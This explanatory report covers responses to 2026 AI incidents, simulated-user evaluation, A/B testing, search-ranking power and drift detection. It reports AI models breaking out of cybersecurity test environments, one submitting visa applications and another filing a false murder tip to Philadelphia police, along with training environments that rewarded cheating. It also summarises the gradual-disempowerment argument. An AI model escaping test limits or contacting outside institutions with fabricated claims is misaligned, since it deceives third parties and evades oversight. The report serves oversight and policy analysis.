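Events after the July disclosures were not necessarily caused by them. The link is clearest for changes in testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own cases. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). OpenAI likewise says it has taken "a series of actions in response".

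Anthropic already had other work under way. The spring security effort had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and during the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as tasks that rewarded cheating. Anthropic admits that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The incidents seem to have redirected an existing effort. A company has an interest in showing that it acted before it had to, but the admission is more believable because it counts against Anthropic's own record.

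In Europe, the law had fixed the start of enforcement in advance, and the incidents gave the AI Office its first targets. The office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Formal investigations aren't certain, but they could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). On December 6, more than four months after Anthropic's first report, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

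The Commission may also lack the power to act. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading.

The causes of institutional responses are hardest to separate in Washington. The June order shows that the White House was already moving towards oversight before the July disclosures. The accord came two months after the disclosures, which may have hastened it, but the dates alone can't prove that. The task force's October demand has a much clearer cause. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried,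 2026) reports that the department processed none of them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) says this incident spurred the task force's first action.

The December deadlines have more than one origin. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies promised controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", wording that closely fits the incidents. But on September 29, House Speaker Mike Johnson had already described the accord as including "external review", according to Gold and Talcott (2026) in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. The idea of outside review therefore predates the October disclosures, though they may have influenced the dates.

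AI companies' promises to hire safety auditors remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company will also hire its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how this kind of arrangement affects pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the study can't show which mattered most, but it gives good reason to ask who picks and pays an AI company's auditor.

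### A false tip in Philadelphia

Institutions can also become part of an AI system's environment without choosing to. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's website about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic was having the model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they didn't rule out submitting forms, according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

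The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Even without the filter, a person would have vetted it first. These safeguards protected the department from acting on the tip, but it had no way of knowing that an AI model had sent it. The department also can't easily withdraw from such contact, because any program can use a form that is open to witnesses.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told Philadelphia's police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable; the full delay was 81 days. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 the same day it told the police, so any demand to correct the model already concerned an older version.

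The two organisations also judged the event by different standards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact", which is a fair description of the effect on the investigation. The police were also concerned about grieving families and systems that affect the city without its knowledge. Both concerns would remain even if every false tip went to spam. Anthropic has ended the process that produced the tip.

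### Fifteen days or 72 hours

Reporting laws create a feedback channel that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

New York's shorter deadline is better for warning others. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and an early report to a regulator could prompt the same search at other companies. The longer deadline of 15 days gives the developer more time to work out the cause, but it may still be too short. Anthropic took a month to revise its first explanation of its own break-ins. New York's approach therefore seems better if regulators treat the first report as provisional and ask for a second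 one later.

Neither deadline would have helped much in Philadelphia, because both start only when the developer learns of an incident. A 72-hour limit on telling the police would have cut the delay from 81 days to 75, and a 15-day limit wouldn't have changed it. Detecting the incident in half the time would have cut the delay to 45 days. The tip also falls outside these laws, since it involved no injury or risk of catastrophe. Reports under these laws would also go to state officials instead of a city's police.

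A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident can discourage the developer from looking for incidents. Requiring developers to monitor for incidents would counter this, as would having independent auditors search for them.

### Developers who help write the rules

Developers also influence the institutions that oversee them. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators of AI models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said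 the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

If an override covered reporting laws such as California's, a developer would have helped to remove one way that regulators learn about the developer's own mistakes. Anthropic isn't the only source of pressure on state laws. In December 2025, ten months before the bill became public, Trump signed an order against a set of state requirements that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "inconsistent and costly."

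Lobbying brings lawmakers information as well as pressure, because developers know more about their systems than anyone else does. A developer's concern for safety is hard to distinguish from self-interest when both are reasons to support the same rule. If an annual audit costs $5 million, it takes 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion a year and 5% from one that earns $100 million. The larger company might support audits because it values safety, because they burden smaller rivals, or both.

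Listing a company as "for" or "against" regulation also hides too much. In August, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. A company could support that and still want a high bar before the government can block a single company's model. A mapper should record the company's position on each provision and who would gain from it.

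### Voters and data centres

People who live near a proposed data centre can vote on whether a company may build it, even if they may never use the AI systems that would run there. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

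Demand for AI leads companies to build more data centers, which raises local costs and opposition. Opposition then restricts building, which makes this a balancing loop. The loop may be weak, because a company that one town rejects can move to another. An AI developer would feel the effect only if so many places refused that computing capacity became scarcer or more expensive.

The results are strong evidence that affected parties can organise even when no company has included them on its map. But they show little about what Americans as a whole think, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already active. They also show little about attitudes to AI itself, since a factory that used as much water might have met the same resistance.

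### Institutions that need people less

Voters can restrain an industry without working for it or buying from it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such influence may weaken as AI replaces people's work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote, spend and protest, and partly because these systems need people's labour and cooperation.
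2. AI could become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of those roles.
3. Competition then pushes companies and governments to make the substitution, even if many of their leaders would prefer not to.
4. As the need for people falls, so does the pressure to serve them. Losses in one area also spread, since companies with more economic power can influence laws and culture.

People can eventually lose influence even if no AI system seeks power, and each step can look reasonable to those who take it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent.

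A government might have less incentive to protect workers if it relied less on their taxes. Suppose it gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A policy that reduces their output by 10% then costs it 8% of its revenue. If AI companies supply 80% of revenue and workers only 20%, the same drop in workers' output costs it 2%. A government also depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order, and replacing them with automated systems could remove that check.

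One objection is that people without economic value to a government can still have power over it. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on their pensions because retired people vote. This is only partly reassuring, since workers support those pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. No similar expectation would protect people in general if AI did most of the work.

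Critics can also argue that AI systems that reliably do what people ask would warn people of the danger and help them resist it. But a company with a perfectly obedient AI system may still replace its staff because its rivals are doing so. Obedience to each user doesn't settle conflicts between users. The disagreement depends on whether AI improves people's ability to negotiate and enforce agreements faster than it intensifies competition, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

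Oil-rich states offer a rough historical test because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. If the argument is right, they should be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. *The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross, 2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980, once governments had taken control of the revenue from foreign companies. Neither result shows what would happen if governments needed almost nobody, because even oil states still needed people as soldiers, officials and teachers.

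Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. Its example suggests that people who want to keep their influence should secure it in law while institutions still depend on them.

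## Testing and updating the map

Most arrows on a map of actors are easier to check than one about what governments would do if they needed few workers, which nobody can yet test. Suppose an online marketplace has an AI tool that ranks products, and its map has an arrow from the ranking to the sellers, who copy whatever comes first. That arrow is almost impossible to disprove, because some seller will eventually copy something. It would be testable if it were written as a specific prediction: "If the tool ranks this item first, sellers will copy it within a month."

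### Predictions that can fail

A testable prediction states which actor will respond, to what change, how, how much and by when. In advance, the mapper also has to define what counts as a copy and estimate how many copies would appear without the change.

Suppose the mapper expects sellers to copy 30% of top-ranked items within a month, while a colleague thinks they ignore the ranking and copy 10% of all items. They watch 20 top-ranked items for a month. If sellers copy 7 of them, that result is about 83 times as likely under the mapper's estimate as under the colleague's, since (0.3/0.1)⁷ × (0.7/0.9)¹³ ≈ 83. If sellers copy 4, the ratio is only about 1.5, which is only weak evidence for the mapper's estimate. Calculating these ratios beforehand shows whether 20 items are enough to distinguish the two estimates.

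Even 7 copies might have another explanation, because the tool puts good products first and sellers may copy good products without looking at the ranking. The mapper needs an experiment on the live system to rule that out, but can explore some predictions earlier in a simulation.

### Simulated sellers, users and populations

In an *agent-based model*, many simulated actors follow simple rules and the modeller watches what happens when they interact. Suppose a top-ranked item earns 10,000 a month, split equally among everyone who sells it. Another 1,000 sellers could copy it, at monthly costs ranging from 1 to 1,000. If they decide one at a time, starting with the seller whose costs are lowest, and can see how many have already copied it, about 100 do so. If they all decide on the first day, based only on the original seller's 10,000, all 1,000 copy it and each earns about 10 a month before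 costs.

In the model, the outcome depends heavily on what sellers can see, so the mapper should find out what they can see in practice. The model isn't evidence that real sellers behave this way, because the mapper wrote its rules.

A *simulated user* is a program, usually a language model, that plays the part of a person in a test. A simulated population is a group of many simulated users. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed language-model characters in a virtual town and tested whether news spread among them. It also had 100 people compare how believable the characters' interview answers were.

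Believability is a weak test of a simulated customer, who can sound human and still accept work that a real customer would send back. In *PersonaForge* (2026), judges who read 64 transcripts and guessed whether each user was real were right 51.6% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

### Replaying a real session

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real sessions in which people and AI agents built things such as web apps and games. Each replay of a session has four steps.

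1. The researchers extract a profile of the user from the original session, covering what the person wanted made, their constraints, preferences and manner, and when they would stop.
2. A new agent receives the user's original first message and files in a fresh workspace.
3. At each later turn, the simulated user receives the profile, the conversation so far and evidence from the workspace, such as text files and error summaries. It gives feedback or stops. Its instructions tell it to accept work only if the evidence supports the agent's claims.
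4. The replay ends when the simulated user stops, or after 30 user turns.

The researchers check whether the replays rank agents in the same order as a reference ranking, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goal, constraints and manner of the person it represents. They can't grade a replay by how closely it matches the original conversation, because the new agent will act differently and the simulated user has to respond to that.

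The researchers also planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users to test whether evaluation methods would catch them. One simulated user favoured a particular agent, another approved broken work, and another revealed every requirement at the start. Methods adapted from four earlier studies caught six, five, six and none of the ten faults. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks, and some combined scores were even better for simulated users that approved broken work. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they designed both the method and the faults. A deployer can likewise plant a fault in its own simulated users and check whether anyone notices.

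### How closely simulated users match real ones

Simulated customers tend to be too easy to deal with. τ-bench, a common test of customer-service agents, normally has a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulated users on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulated user.

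People wrote short messages 29% of the time, while GPT-4o, simulating customers, did so 1% of the time. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%. The simulated customers also volunteered details that the agent would otherwise have had to ask for, and were less likely to accuse the agent of anything. A prompt written to correct such differences brought some habits closer to people's but made the overall match worse.

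More capable models haven't solved the problem. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when recent leading models played the customer, against 63.6% with real people. That human figure is identical to the one from the 451 people, whose agent ran on the older GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused it, part of the gap between simulated and real customers comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent. Models trained to imitate users came within 10.3 points of the human figure, while every general-purpose model was at least 14.9 points away.

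The choice of simulated user also affects the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, which moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then tried 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE, so a deployer that relied on it would misjudge the agent's performance more for AAVE speakers, for whom the agent also succeeded less often.

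On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of that difference is probably luck, because an agent will usually do better on another try at tasks chosen for five straight failures. Luck can't explain the gap between dialects, since both groups drew from the same tasks.

Simulated people can also know too much, a problem called the "curse of knowledge". *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated pupils had this problem and simulated customers understated real differences between groups.

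Simulated users can still be useful for comparing many versions of an agent. The 451-person study recommends using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking of agents holds. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) suggests first replaying tasks whose human results are already known, to see whether the simulated users succeed and fail where people did.

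### Simulated populations

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to copy particular people. An AI voice program interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and a language model then answered survey questions as each person. The original main finding, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats, was that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

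A revised version from November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5 and gives a fuller picture.

| How the answer was predicted | Matched the person's survey answer |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model told the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

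Dividing a method's accuracy by people's own consistency (79.5%) makes every method look better than it is. Giving everyone the most common answer is 59.3% accurate, which already scores 75% on that scale. A stricter measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a method closes. The richest simulation closes about two thirds of it, and one built on demographics closes about a twentieth. A mapper who asks a chatbot to "answer as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio" therefore learns very little about any particular nurse.

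The interviews didn't help predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, the richest simulation had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would make the average choice (0.28). People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. This is a serious weakness for mapping, since most arrows on the map concern what people do when they have something to gain or lose.

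Simulations also exaggerated how much people respond to a change. Across five published experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the human effect when the simulation used only demographics, and 4.9 times when it used interviews and surveys. The simulations still ranked the effects by size nearly correctly (a correlation of 0.92 for the richest version), though five experiments are few. A simulation could help choose which of several changes to test first, but not how many people to test it on. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a team relying on a forecast 4.9 times too large would recruit about 1/24 of the people it needed.

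*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports predicting the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time. Its scoring gives half a point when the simulation shows no difference, so a system that never showed one would score 50%. The opinion surveys also came from survey families used in training, and on new questions two comparison systems matched real answers more closely than the paper's own system did.

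A model update can also change the simulated people. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, given only demographics, produced answers with 70% of the spread of real people's answers, while the older GPT-4o narrowed the spread very little. A deployer that replaces the model behind its simulated population needs to check the new simulated population against real people again.

### Vending-Bench and the real shops

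Andon Labs, which runs the San Francisco shop, also built a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent manages a vending machine by doing many simple tasks, and its performance often gets worse over a long run. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena several agents compete, each with one machine.

Long runs were also a problem in the real shops. Luna lost track of its own attendance policy, and Anthropic sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and its "CEO" had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

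They also revealed things that a model of sales and stock would be unlikely to show. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Someone building a vending-machine simulation would have no obvious reason to include a theft witness who might be offered a job. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. The customers' interest in such tricks also faded over time, which would be hard to simulate.

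The simulation can run the same year with and without a CEO agent and change nothing else, which Anthropic couldn't do in its real shop. But only the real shop can reveal new surprises, so it makes sense to run it on a small scale first, add its surprises to the simulation, and then use the simulation to compare remedies.

### When an A/B test gives the wrong answer

After release, a deployer can test an arrow by randomly varying the system's output and observing what happens. In an ordinary *A/B test*, some users get version A, others get version B, and the difference in their results estimates the effect of the change.

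An estimate of a tool's effect can be badly wrong if users affect one another. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 interviews, and a jobs site gives half of them a tool that improves their CVs. Those with the tool get 70 interviews and the others get 30. Their success rates are 14% and 6%, an apparent gain of 8 points, because the tool moved interviews from one group to the other. When the site gives everyone the tool, there are still only 100 interviews, so everyone's chance is 10%, the same as before the tool existed.

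A better design randomises whole groups that have little contact, such as separate cities, or switches the entire site between versions from week to week. Both approaches give fewer independent comparisons, so they take longer. Switching also fails if one week's version affects behaviour the next week. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* argued in 2005 that even the owner of the most popular search engine couldn't run a clean experiment on its ranking, because each earlier choice would have lasting effects on which pages people visit and link to.

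Randomising can also harm the people in the test. The home-services marketplace Thumbtack considered shuffling all its search results, but customers would have missed good matches. It instead swapped one pair of neighbouring results at random in each search it tested, as *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes.

### How far search order steers clicks

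Outsiders can run such experiments too. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how far Google can steer clicks without access to its software. Their 85 participants installed a browser extension that, for each search, either left the page alone or applied a random change, such as swapping the first two results or hiding advertisements. The extension took about 40 milliseconds and acted before the page appeared. It kept the same arrangement when a search was repeated, so that participants wouldn't notice results moving.

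The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data because people might have been thinking about the study then. They analysed 45,625 clicks from September 2023 to January 2024, nearly all of them on Google.

- Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks.
- Moving it down two places cost it more than half.
- Moving it down one place and adding advertisements and shopping boxes cost it 66%, among the 3.2% of searches where Google normally shows such a box.

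Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so Google's click records would seem to confirm almost any of these rankings. Quality still affected clicks, because Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did there.

The experiment gives a lower limit on Google's performative power, its ability to steer people through its choices. The formal definition is

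P = max over *f* of the average over users *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))],

where *z*(*u*) is what user *u* does now, *z_f*(*u*) is what the same user would do if the platform took action *f*, and "dist" measures the difference. Since P is the largest effect of any available action, every single action that an experiment tests gives a value that P must at least equal.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner turn this into an estimate for one website. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. If the average effect for those two positions is 0.8 × 66%, a cautious figure, Google could redirect about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30%, of the site's search traffic. The calculation assumes that one user's clicks don't affect another's, which is reasonable over short periods because people rarely see each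 other's searches.

The participants were people the researchers knew and trusted, so they may not be typical. In its case against Google, the European Commission reported a similar effect in Britain when a search result moved two places, which makes the finding more believable. The finding is weaker evidence about a lasting change, because people who kept seeing poor results at the top might learn to scroll down or use another search engine.

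The effect is smaller in search advertising. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study in which an advertisement in the first slot got 21% more clicks than it would have in the second. A marketplace should therefore measure the effect of position on its own site. To find out whether sellers copy top-ranked items, it would have to keep each random swap in place for the whole month, since sellers won't respond to an order that lasts for one search.

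### Estimating feedback from two retraining rounds

A platform that retrains its model can estimate feedback strength, the β of the watch-time equation, from its own predictions. Suppose predictions for a video run 0, 5 and 9 over two rounds of retraining, with no penalty on large predictions. The part of watch time that doesn't depend on the model is the same in both rounds, so it cancels when the platform subtracts one round from the next:

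β = (9 − 5) / (5 − 0) = 0.8.

The independent part is then 5 − 0.8 × 0 = 5 minutes, and the predictions will converge to 5 / (1 − 0.8) = 25 minutes. The platform learns this after two rounds instead of dozens. If training includes a penalty δ, the platform multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ. For many videos at once, Hardt uses a ratio that combines the changes in all their predictions.

A third round provides a check. If β is 0.8 and nothing else has changed, the next prediction should be 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 12.2. A very different number means an assumption is wrong.

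Changes in conditions between rounds can ruin the estimate. Suppose β is still 0.8, but school holidays raise the independent part from 5 to 7 minutes in the second round. The prediction becomes 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 11, and the ratio is (11 − 5) / 5 = 1.2. The platform would wrongly conclude that its predictions will grow without limit, when the ratio is above 0.8 only because children have more free time. The ratio is also misleading if viewers' response to promotion changes between rounds. And a single ratio for all videos hides differences between those that gain a lot from promotion and those that don't.

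Measurement error matters most when feedback is strong. If the last prediction were 9.5 instead of 9, the estimate of β would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9, but the long-run forecast would double from 25 to 50. When predictions have nearly stopped changing, the platform is estimating β by dividing one tiny difference by another, so it should deliberately change its output instead.

### Telling the system's drift from other drift

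*Drift* is a change over time in the data that a system receives. A deployer that sees drift needs to know how much of it the system caused. Retraining may be enough when the cause is external, such as a change in the weather, but it can strengthen a feedback loop that the system started.

The simplest method is to leave some places without the system and compare them with places that use it. Suppose complaints per 1,000 cases rise from 10 to 16 in benefit offices that use an AI tool and from 10 to 13 in offices that don't. Outside conditions then account for 3 of the 6 extra complaints and the tool for the other 3. This assumes that complaints would have risen equally in both sets of offices without the tool, and that the tool doesn't affect offices without it, for instance by sending them more applicants.

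Where everyone uses the same system, the deployer can vary its predictions instead. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a method called CheckerBoard:

1. Divide incoming cases into groups by some feature, such as the length of a video.
2. For a set period, give each group a fixed prediction, regardless of what the model would say. The platform might treat short videos as popular and long ones as unpopular.
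3. Swap the predictions for the next period, and keep alternating.
4. Compare how each group's share of cases changed under one prediction and under the other.

If creators upload more short videos while the platform promotes short ones, and more long videos after it switches to promoting long ones, the predictions are causing the drift. A general fashion for short videos would continue regardless of which kind the platform promoted.

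Longer periods made real feedback easier to detect, because creators, or whoever is responding, need time to react. The method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs without feedback, far above its nominal threshold of 1%. The researchers tested it only on artificial data and on real data to which they had added feedback. A platform could use it to decide what to investigate, but a single alarm doesn't prove there is feedback.

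Arbitrary predictions are tolerable for videos but not for benefits or loans. Using them in only a fraction of cases reduces the harm but also weakens the feedback that the method is meant to detect. A benefits office would do better to introduce a tool in different places at different times and compare the results.

### When to revise the map

Some changes should trigger a review before they take effect.

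| Trigger | What to ask | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | Whom can the system now reach? | Internet access put real companies within reach of Claude models during tests |
| New user group | What do these people want, and what will they try? | Reporters got Claudius to give away its stock |
| New supplier | What can it change or withhold? | An update to a supplier's language model could reorder job applicants |
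| New rule | Who gains a duty or a power, and when? | A deployer can become a provider under the AI Act |
| New model version | Do earlier tests still hold? | Some models copied a teammate's cheating and others didn't |

A failed prediction should also trigger a review, as should an incident involving someone who isn't on the map. Slow changes, such as customers growing bored, are easy to miss, so the map needs scheduled reviews too. A review every three months would suit a system whose model changes a few times a year.

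A reviewer can learn from past behaviour only if the deployer kept the right records. A useful log would contain:

- the date and the versions of the model, instructions and tools;
- what the system showed or did, to which kind of actor, and whether chance decided it;
- what the actor did next, including ignoring or overriding the system;
- outside events that could explain a change, such as a holiday or a new law;
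- each prediction from the map, with its deadline, its probability and the result.

The log doesn't have to record everything about people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stored the position of each click and the arrangement of the page, but not the search terms or the sites people visited.

Anyone should be able to report a missing actor, including staff, users, suppliers and people who have never used the system. For example, the employee who mentioned the onion law had no official part in Claudius's contract. Each report should go to someone who didn't draw the map, with a deadline for adding the actor or writing down the reason for leaving it out. If the person who reported the actor disagrees with the decision, a second reviewer should look at the report.

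The deployer can't rely only on reports to update the map, because some affected parties don't know that the system exists. The Philadelphia police, for example, couldn't have told Anthropic that they were missing from its map. The deployer also has to search its own logs for outside organisations that the system has contacted, compare them with the map, and tell the organisations it finds how to reply.
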